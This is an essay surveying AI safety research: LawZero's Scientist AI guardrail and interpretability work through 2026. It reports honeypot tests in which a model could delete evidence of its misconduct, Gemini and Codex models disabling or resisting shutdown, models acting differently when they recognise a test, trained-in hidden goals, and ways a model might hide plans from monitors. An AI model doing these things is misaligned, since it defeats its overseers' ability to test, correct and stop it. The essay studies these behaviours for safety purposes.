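Scientist AI is an attempt to change the model. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it as an alternative to the agents that AI companies are racing to build. They intended it to speed up science, check the actions of other AI systems, and help people build even more capable AI safely. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it.

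LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals, and the means to affect the world. It wants to increase an AI's intelligence while limiting the other two. Such an AI could predict how a fraudster would deceive a pensioner without itself trying to deceive anyone. In this respect it resembles Olah's microscope AI, except that people would ask it questions instead of studying its internal workings.

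*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed account. They think today's models pick up unwanted goals first from pretraining, which teaches a model to imitate people, who have goals, and then from reinforcement learning, which rewards it for the effect of its answers on whoever grades them. They want to remove both influences.

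To avoid imitation, they would rewrite the training data so that it separates facts from things people have said. In an invented example, 90% of new batteries are safe. The makers of safe batteries always call them safe, and so do 80% of the makers of unsafe ones. A network that imitates announcements learns to write "safe" 98% of the time. Scientist AI would record only that the maker *said* the battery was safe, and treat its actual safety as a hidden fact to infer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a battery is safe, given that its maker says so, is

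$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 92\%.$$

In practice nobody supplies these percentages, so the system would have to estimate how reliable manufacturers are from other evidence, such as recalls and laboratory tests. For difficult questions, a component called the Explainer proposes possible explanations, and the main network, the Predictor, estimates how likely each is and averages over them. Its probabilities are meant to be *calibrated*, so that about 70% of the statements to which it assigns a 70% probability turn out to be true.

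Much of this is still a specification. The authors state what rewriting the data must achieve but give no complete algorithm for it. They also assume that a network trained this way will learn to tell "X is true" from "people say X" in subjects like politics, where the data contain few direct observations, and they acknowledge that this must be tested experimentally.

To remove the other influence, they require *consequence-invariant* training, in which an answer's effects on the world never count for or against the network. Suppose a published forecast can start a run on a bank. If developers kept whichever version of the system proved most accurate after release, they would favour a version that predicts a run and so causes one. Under this rule, developers train and select the system on a fixed set of data. They may add later events to the data for a future version, but only as ordinary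 records of what happened.

An organisation may find it difficult to follow this rule strictly. People who use several versions of a system will prefer some to others, and a developer who acts on those preferences is selecting for the effects of the system's answers.

### How the guardrail would work

LawZero intends to use the Predictor first as a guardrail that checks what another AI system proposes to do. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and a separate program blocks the patch if they exceed fixed limits.

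Bengio and colleagues define the rule for releasing an answer, and developers could apply the same rule to actions. Let $p_1$ be the predicted probability of some specified harm if the system goes ahead, and $p_0$ the probability if it does nothing. The guardrail blocks the action if

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \ge \alpha,$$

where the designers choose $\alpha$. Suppose the patch raises the chance of a hospital's computers failing from 1% to 3%. The left-hand side is then about 1.1, so a guardrail with $\alpha = 0.5$ blocks it. The difference would be almost the same for an increase from one in a million to three in a million, so the rule is strict about small risks unless the designers set a floor below which they ignore them.

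The rule is less strict about risks that build up. An agent could take ten steps that each add 0.4 and pass every check. If the effects add up, a 1% chance of harm would rise to 36%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and say a real deployment would need a separate check on the whole series, such as a fixed risk budget. The rule also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which isn't true of a system that adjusts a patient's ventilator.

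A guardrail also has to be capable enough to assess the system it monitors. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says it must be "at least as smart as the AI agent". Someone would therefore have to train a second system on the scale of the best existing ones and pay to run both. Whether developers would accept that cost is part of the wider dispute over adoption.

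### Whether it would stay free of goals

Leaving goals out of the training signal doesn't guarantee that the network will have none. Bengio and colleagues try to show that dangerous ones are very unlikely. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its own guardrail, raises the risk of a specified harm above an acceptable level. Their main theorem is

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

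If all the Predictors that random starting weights could produce were sorted into groups by accuracy, $R$ would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous result is at most one in a million. With the same $R$ and a $C$ of 100 million, the theorem allows a chance of 10%. The proof takes only a few lines, assuming such a $C$ exists, so the strength of the guarantee depends almost entirely on the sizes of $C$ and $R$. The authors say nobody can calculate either directly.

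They argue that $R$ is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. To allow this, its guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all of them is $10^{-20000}$.

The paper gives this number only for a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small because it does assume independence, which is a poor assumption for a neural network, where the same weights produce every answer. A Predictor that underestimates the harm of flattery would misjudge thousands of conversations for the same reason. If one in a million equally accurate Predictors had this fault, and it was enough to cause the harm, $R$ would be at least one in a million.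 Sycophancy in today's chatbots shows that networks learn general faults of this kind.

The case for a small $C$ is better. Training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers bring about, so nothing pushes it directly towards harmful plans. It might still be pushed indirectly, because a network has to represent how people scheme in order to predict them well, and it might come to use that ability itself. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to distort many answers, which would make it less accurate. They require training to give questions about safety a minimum weight so that these errors count. They admit that the network could hold beliefs it never expresses in words, a problem they say they have only partly solved.

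One of their toy examples shows another gap in the definition of consequence-invariance. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the system's published forecasts affect which way it goes. A Predictor that satisfies the definition cannot steer the number towards 5, because it would have to steer equally hard towards −5, but it can steer the number towards 0. The definition excludes a goal only if the world contains a matching alternative that the system has no reason to treat differently.

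Researchers could test parts of the argument by training many Predictors independently and searching for dangerous ones among those of similar accuracy. If they found many, $R$ would not be small. Finding none would be much weaker evidence that $R$ is small, since the search might have missed them.

### Why people might turn it into an agent anyway

The idea of an AI that only answers questions is older than LawZero. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that people build "tool AI", which would work like a map program that suggests routes and leaves the driving to its user. The best-known reply, Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argued that agents will outcompete tools because having a person approve every step makes the work slower and more expensive. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools. An agent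 can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and what to think about next, so even someone who only wants good answers has a reason to train one.

Events since then have mostly supported him. Developers now sell their leading models as agents that write code and use other software.

The Scientist AI design answers part of the argument about intelligence. Its Explainer chooses what to think about, and developers can train it to find explanations that fit existing data without rewarding it for any effect on the world. But somebody still has to run new experiments, and an AI that could choose and run them itself would probably learn faster.

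The design has no comparable answer to the economic argument. A short program could use the Predictor to estimate which of a thousand plans would earn the most money, then carry out that plan. Together, the program and the Predictor would be an agent, even if the Predictor itself had no goals. Bengio and colleagues expect people to build agents around the Predictor, and want those agents to consist of code that people can inspect, with the Predictor as a check. Their proof doesn't cover the safety of such agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is now researching them.

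Gwern's argument is about what people will want to build. It shows that a Predictor without goals would not be enough to stop people from building dangerous agents, but it doesn't show that the Predictor would develop goals of its own. An honest Predictor could still help people who want to build safer agents, but it would help people who don't care about safety just as much.

### What LawZero has built so far

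LawZero has published far more theory than experiment. In late November 2026 its research page listed one experimental paper, by Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues, who tested ordinary language models. They disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, either by switching part of it off or by adding random noise, then asked the model which sentence it had been reading when this happened. Models with 8 to 32 billion weights could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy.

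The models could also learn from examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. This matters for safety because developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, so a model that detects this might infer that it is in training and behave differently. The result is a useful warning about evaluations, but not evidence that a Scientist AI would be accurate or free of goals. In its July 2026 announcement, LawZero said that the team had proposed experiments to test its assumptions, but it reported no results from them.

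LawZero started with about $30 million, according to TRT World, and planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models before seeking funds for a frontier-scale version. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for more researchers and for computing in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

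The grant is large for a nonprofit but not for a developer of frontier models. At an assumed US$2 per chip per hour, renting the roughly 100,000 chips that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra would exhaust the grant in about six weeks. No Scientist AI exists at that scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026.

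## What interpretability delivered when it was tested, 2023 to 2026

Segerie had found no realistic task at which mechanistic interpretability beat ordinary methods, and researchers had by then begun to look for one. Most of their tests involved the sparse autoencoder, a tool designed to separate the features that a network mixes together through superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

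Suppose, in an invented example, that a layer with only two neurons has to store three features. The network can give each feature its own direction, with 120 degrees between them:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

If only the first feature is present, the two neurons output $(1, 0)$. A later layer can check for a feature by multiplying each output by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. This gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, which the network can treat as zero. If the first two features are present together, the neurons output $(0.5, 0.87)$, and both features appear at half strength. If all three are present, the outputs cancel to zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only for features that rarely appear together, like the cars and dogs in InceptionV1.

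Anyone who looks at the first neuron alone sees a number that depends on all three features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that searches for the directions. It turns the activity $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f_i$, then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \max(0,\; Wx + b), \qquad \hat x = \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the directions $d_i$, which all keep a length of 1, to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

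$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity, and the second penalises the use of many features. Suppose $x$ is $(1, 0)$, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the autoencoder has found the three directions. The strengths $(1, 0, 0)$ rebuild $x$ exactly, for a loss of 0.1. The strengths $(1.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ also rebuild it exactly, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel, but the loss is 0.25. Training therefore favours the description with one feature, which is easier to read. The penalty also introduces a small error, because the strengths $(0.95, 0, 0)$ rebuild $x$ less accurately but have a lower loss, 0.0975.

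To find out what a feature stands for, people read the passages that activate it most, or have an AI system read them. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) reports that researchers at Anthropic, the company he runs, identified more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for music that expresses discontent. When they turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. They also traced some circuits. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

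Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, so 30 million would be about 3% of them. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check that estimate against, or to check whether the features a sparse autoencoder finds are the true ones. Researchers have had to judge sparse autoencoders by whether they help with other tasks.

### An auditing game with a hidden goal

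The first such job was auditing, which Olah ranked highest in 2019. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported an auditing game, this time with a language model. One group trained a hidden goal into the model, and other groups tried to find it. Amodei gives a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task as an example of such a fault. He writes that multiple teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

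The game was a good test because it had a right answer that the auditors couldn't see in advance, but it was easier than a real audit. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), points out that the auditors received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were suspicious ones used to train the goal into the model. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated search through text. A goal that arose by accident during reinforcement learning might leave no such documents behind. The team still thought highly of the work and doubted only that these solutions would carry over to a real hidden goal.

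### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

DeepMind's own test was less encouraging. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful requests from users, including those disguised with a *jailbreak*, text meant to get around a model's safeguards. They used Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion weights.

The standard method is a *linear probe*. It computes a score $s = w \cdot x + b$ from the network's activity $x$, where $w$ and $b$ are fitted to examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The probe can use any pattern in the activity, including accidental ones. The researchers expected that a probe restricted to a few sparse autoencoder features would have to rely on meaningful concepts, and so would cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

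The researchers fitted the probes on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 1,014 similar prompts and 3,850 from other sources, which included jailbreaks that were not in the fitting data. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters. The researchers measured the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. For the linear probe, this was 100% on the fitting prompts and the similar test prompts, and 99.9% on the prompts from other sources.

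No single autoencoder feature could match this even on the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap. When the researchers fitted a linear probe to the rebuilt activity $\hat x$ instead of $x$, performance barely changed on the training prompts but fell by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of what the autoencoder had discarded as error was therefore information about harmful intent.

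The one success was finding a flaw in the training data. While checking which features separated the two groups of training prompts, Smith and colleagues found one for question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected the data before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But a simpler method might have found the same flaw. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results from simple methods when they looked for accidental patterns and poor data. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

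Two of those researchers also worked on DeepMind's test, so the two studies are not fully independent. Anthropic had found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders when it looked for misuse of biology, though DeepMind's researchers suspected that a better probe would remove that advantage. The comparison also favours probes, because they need labelled examples and this task had thousands. Sparse autoencoders are most useful when someone doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model and so has nothing to label. The question-mark feature is a small example.

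DeepMind's team nevertheless gave work on sparse autoencoders lower priority. It had hoped they would make models easy to read in general, and a few successes on narrow tasks did not justify the effort the field was putting into them.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

A few months later, interpretability helped with a safety problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic tested the model on 100 "honeypot" scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave when it seems nobody will notice. In one, company emails reveal that a scan will soon expose the model's misconduct, and that the model can delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the scenarios, but more than 80% of its responses included a remark that the situation looked like a test.

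Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how its researchers checked whether one result explained the other. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the finished model with an earlier version. The feature that had grown most on the honeypots was one for fake or suspicious content. They collected ten features related to testing or fiction, and made four more directions without an autoencoder. For one of these they gave the model the sentences "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario" and subtracted the second pattern of activity from the first. This gives a *steering vector* $v$. While the model worked on a scenario, they replaced its activity $x$ at every token with

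$$x' = x - c\,v,$$

where the researchers chose $c$ to be large enough to change the model's behaviour but not so large that it produced nonsense. All 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Some also made it misbehave, and Anthropic repeated the experiment on other evaluations.

| Evaluation | Normal responses that mention a test | Normal misbehaviour | Misbehaviour with awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, for comparison |
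|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

The 8–9% figure comes from the most effective directions; most of the others gave between 0% and 5%. With 100 prompts, 8–9% is too close to the older model's 11% to count as better. It also isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, since people don't usually put it in situations designed to elicit misbehavior.

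To test whether any strong disturbance would make the model misbehave, the researchers subtracted ten random features of the same size and saw no misbehaviour. It is harder to rule out that the directions also contained something related to ethics, so that removing them directly weakened the model's scruples. Anthropic considers this less likely because the sentence pairs mention neither good nor bad behaviour. The model also skipped its usual reasoning aloud when it deleted the incriminating files, which might mean the disturbance had impaired its thinking.

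So the audit shows that the perfect score was partly due to the test, but not that the model was hiding bad intentions. Recognising a test may just remind a model of its principles. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* also finds no sign of secret misalignment in the results. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could observe only its behaviour. It could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rate of deception, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic could at least roughly estimate the size of the effect.

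This is probably the best answer so far to Segerie's challenge. The obvious alternative is to write more realistic tests, which is difficult when the model can recognise AI-written text. But DeepMind's team noted that a steering vector from a single pair of sentences worked best, despite years of work on sparse autoencoders. The difference was smaller in longer simulated conversations, and Anthropic found that both the "fake or suspicious content" feature and the vector for fictional scenarios had broad effects. The autoencoder had been most useful earlier, when it helped the researchers work out what to look for.

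### Google DeepMind gives up on full understanding

These results persuaded Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind to change its goal. The team had hoped, as Olah had in 2019, to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team now thinks this goal is far out of reach. Larger sparse autoencoders keep finding new concepts in what smaller ones left as error, and the error shows no sign of going away. When researchers switch off one part of a network to see what it does, other parts often take over its function. Modern systems also work through long chains of reasoning and use outside software, so researchers have to explain much more than a single prediction.

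The team regrets spending much of 2024 designing autoencoders that rebuilt activity more accurately with fewer features, without knowing how low the error had to be for any practical purpose. It now starts from a goal that matters for safety and chooses a *proxy task*, which can be measured on today's models and where success would be evidence of progress on the goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from acting differently under test, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, even if these involve no interpretability.

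In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program. A DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. Once the prompt stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The team needed no tools for looking inside the network to find or fix the problem. But when the research group Palisade later tried the same instruction on some of OpenAI's Codex models, the models still occasionally resisted shutdown. The DeepMind team could only guess why, since it had no access to those models.

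The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI is two to five years away. It also believes that research progresses faster when it is frequently checked against reality, which would be a reason to work this way even if AGI were 20 years off. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models. If they don't, success on today's proxy tasks may not carry over to them, though the team notes that nearly all experimental safety research would have the same problem.

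A proxy task can also mislead researchers. A lie detector might learn to spot a model that writes "I should lie now" but miss one that deceives more carefully. The team therefore advises researchers to keep checking whether a proxy still tracks the goal, which is sensible but hard to do when no example of the real problem exists yet.

Richard Ngo objected, much as he had to Segerie, that nobody can foresee the uses of a science before it exists. He added that considering only plans that pay off within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to keep doing it, but thinks too many people already choose such work because they enjoy it.

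However, its own best example gives Ngo some support. Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic did the steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 after wondering what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for confirming a result but not for reaching one. DeepMind's team answers that his group had unusually good judgement and early access to new frontier models, where interesting discoveries are easy to come across. Most researchers have neither advantage, so the advice may still be right for them.

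### The case for the larger aim

Amodei wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, a check-up that would very probably find problems such as deception or a desire for power. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years. Anthropic had also set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, but his longer estimate put the scan between 2030 and 2035. He recognises that the two are in a race. His plan needs extra time as well as good research, so he wants the United States to use export controls on chips to build a lead of one or two years and use part of it for interpretability. That lead would be too short if AI arrived by 2027 and the scan took until 2030 or later. However, a scan that finds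 most problems might require much less than a full explanation of a network, so DeepMind's team could also work towards it without contradicting its own position.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding models. He compares current methods to debugging a program by adding print statements, which each reveal a little. Full understanding would be like using a debugger that shows everything at once, including wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. This would matter most for a model that might be scheming, because it would behave the same whether or not it was. Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and predicting which changes would break a safety method requires knowing why it works, not just having seen it succeed.

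Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature should be active, replace the real activity with what the explanation predicts, and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. All existing methods score exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. Gao thinks this leaves plenty of room to measure progress. DeepMind's team would see raising these scores as another case of improving a number without knowing what the improvement is good for.

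As evidence of progress, Gao compares two explanations of similarly simple behaviours. One, from 2022, covered how a small language model works out which of two people a sentence refers to. That circuit included over two dozen attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, making more than 1,500 in total. His team's recent circuits need about six channels and neurons. But the team found them in new models it had trained to have few connections, so the comparison shows that people can build a small model that is easier to understand, not yet that they can understand an existing one. Gao thinks the method could be extended to existing models, and he hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, as a step towards doing the same for later models.

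Going from GPT-1 to a frontier model would take a long time. One supporter of Gao's approach argued that researchers should judge it by where it could lead after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI systems. The approach therefore needs either long timelines or AI that can do much of the research before becoming dangerous. The supporter's reason for accepting the wait was that full understanding might let developers correct the cause of a problem, instead of training against a detector and risking the concealment that Olah had warned about.

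Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott rejected the larger aim and called the quest for mechanistic interpretability misguided. A reader of Gao's essay argued that this aim might be impossible because a capable AI has absorbed more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the difficulty, because being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. The reader still wanted people to pursue most of the projects Gao supports, since they might produce useful new tools and seemed more likely to remain relevant to future systems.

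Sceptics also complain that interpretability has contributed little to AI in general. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives several counterexamples, including better language model designs that came from the discovery of induction heads. These are evidence that the findings are real, but they also show interpretability making AI more powerful, which Segerie had concluded was not happening to a significant degree.

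### Evidence from 2026

The case against relying on sparse autoencoders became stronger in February 2026. The true features of a real network are unknown, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data built from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real networks may be easier or harder than this artificial data, but the result weakens the hope of using this tool to list all of a model's features. It is less relevant to Gao's plan, which doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders.

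In July 2026 Wes Gurnee, Lindsey and others at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory that a small part of the brain's activity enters a shared "workspace", where a person can report it and use it for deliberate reasoning. Most brain activity, such as adjusting posture, is automatic, and the person is unaware of it.

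The researchers looked for something similar with a method they call the Jacobian lens. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that it measures the effect of internal activity on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. In outline, if $x$ is the activity at some point in the network and $y$ is the later output, the lens uses the average rate of change

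$$J = E\!\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}\right].$$

Averaging removes effects peculiar to one sentence and leaves the words that a pattern of activity generally makes more likely. The lens can therefore pick out concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. In the question about Dallas, the lens should show "Texas" partway through the network, even though the model writes only "Austin".

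The researchers call these concepts the *J-space*. They report that a model can describe what is in the J-space, hold a concept there on request, and use the J-space for the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. *The Model's Inner Stage* (Goltsev, 2026), a summary on a company's blog, reports that removing the J-space destroys flexible reasoning but that the model can still write fluent text.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who study the workspace theory, see several close similarities to the human workspace in a band of layers in the middle of the network (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*). They discussed the work with Lindsey while it was in progress, and Anthropic's team changed its report partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is expert review rather than an independent replication. *J-Space* (2026) notes that researchers have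 announced many earlier ways to read a language model's mind, and the history of sparse autoencoders is a good reason to wait for comparisons with simpler methods.

If the finding holds up, it could be very useful for safety. A plan to deceive people usually takes several steps of reasoning, and a model might be unable to carry out those steps without using the J-space. Developers could then look for such plans in a small, fairly readable part of the network without having to explain the rest. But a model might learn to keep its plans out of the J-space, particularly if developers penalised it for what they saw there.

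The workspace paper gives some support to Ngo and Lindsey, because it is basic science on a large model and would have been hard to plan from a proxy task. It gives less support to the hope of understanding a network completely, since most of a network's processing lies outside the J-space. DeepMind's team would also want to know whether the lens detects lies better than a linear probe does.

On the evidence up to late 2026, the pragmatic side has the better case for work that has to produce results within a few years. Its strongest example changed how a company assessed a real model, while full explanations still exist only for simple behaviours in small models. This evidence can't show that Gao's approach would fail if given another ten years. The pragmatic side's advantage is modest, because in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues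 still consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the important failures that behavioural tests miss.

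## Using interpretability to shape training, 2025 to 2026

Auditing and steering examine or adjust a network after it has been trained. Olah's larger hope in 2019 was that people would design networks deliberately, and OpenAI and Goodfire have since taken steps in that direction. OpenAI has trained small language models whose internal workings people can read, and Goodfire has tried to control what a model learns from its training data.

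### Forcing most weights to zero

Each neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to thousands of others, and researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to untangle the resulting computations after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the tangle from forming. Leo Gao, who led the work, also defended the goal of fully understanding models.

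They trained transformers on Python code in the usual way, but after every update they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero could return if a later update made it large enough. Because each neuron had only a few connections, the network had little room to spread one concept over many neurons.

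The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the network held at its average activity.

One task is to close quoted text in Python with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has 12 nodes (neurons and other small components) and 9 connections.

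| Part of the network | What it computes | Text opens with a double mark | Text opens with a single mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron in the first layer | Whether this token is a quotation mark | Positive | Positive |
| Another neuron in the first layer | Which kind of mark it is | Positive | Negative |
| An attention head in a later layer | Copies the kind of mark to the end of the text | Positive | Negative |
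| Output | The closing mark | Double | Single |

The attention head has to find the opening mark among all the other tokens. Let $k_i$ be the output of the "is it a mark?" neuron at token $i$, $v_i$ the output of the "which kind?" neuron, and $c$ a fixed strength. The head computes

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{c k_i}}{\sum_j e^{c k_j}}.$$

For example, if the text has ten tokens, $c$ is 8, and $k_i$ is 1 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere, that mark gets 99.7% of the head's attention. The output is therefore very close to the mark's $v_i$, which is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one.

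Gao and colleagues checked that the model fails at the task when they remove only this circuit. The four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit. The researchers are therefore optimistic that someone could find such a circuit by following the connections, without knowing in advance which task to look for.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. For a given number of brackets, the average falls as the text gets longer, so a long nested list can have a lower average than a short flat one. For example, two opening brackets in 40 tokens average 0.05, while one in 10 tokens averages 0.1. From this, the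 researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

The researchers knew where the model would fail before they tested it, which is what Olah hoped deliberate design would provide. But they chose these circuits because the circuits looked simple, and each one took about a day of a researcher's time. The simplified account of the bracket circuit also leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons.

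### What readability costs

On average, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing more weights made a model easier to read but worse at prediction. Adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both readability and prediction. However, keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was difficult.

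A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable ordinary model, both to train and to run. Even at the low end, a sparse model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would need about 10 million chips instead of roughly 100,000, running for the same length of time. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues think the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model.

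The researchers want to use sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and linked the two with small translators called bridges. They changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type from double to single, then translated the change into the ordinary model's activity. This made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. They suggest training sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, or building one that covers only a narrow subject such as deception.

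OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the project "a very ambitious bet". In a post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao wrote that he accepts the downside of having to train a special model because the circuits are so clean. He is therefore using sparse training mainly as a scientific tool, not proposing it as a way to build products.

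### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the work using small models trained on simple stories. He mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but he also found that the circuit search can produce a circuit the model doesn't use.

He first tested the search on a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when Leo went to the woods", the model had to continue with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. No model had learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. If a search can switch off any part of a large network, then for almost any task, some combination of the remaining parts may happen to perform it.

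In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. Drori ran the search on sentences where one person was male and the other female. A circuit can get these right by reading the first name, or by reading the second name and choosing the opposite. The search often found a circuit that used the second name. Such a circuit fails when both people are the same sex, but the full model got 81% of those sentences right, so the full model must have been using another method.

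Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. Unlike OpenAI, he set the removed parts to zero instead of to their average because this gave smaller circuits, though he later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones. Circuits found that way needed about 100 nodes just to choose between "he" and "she". One commenter suggested a stricter test, in which an opponent tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which unused parts to switch back on. A circuit that works only because everything else is off would fail this test.

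Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the search altogether. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they removed one weight at a time and had a language model describe where in the text this changed the predictions. A good description should identify nearly all the places where the weight matters. They accepted a description only if restoring the weight just in the places it described undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

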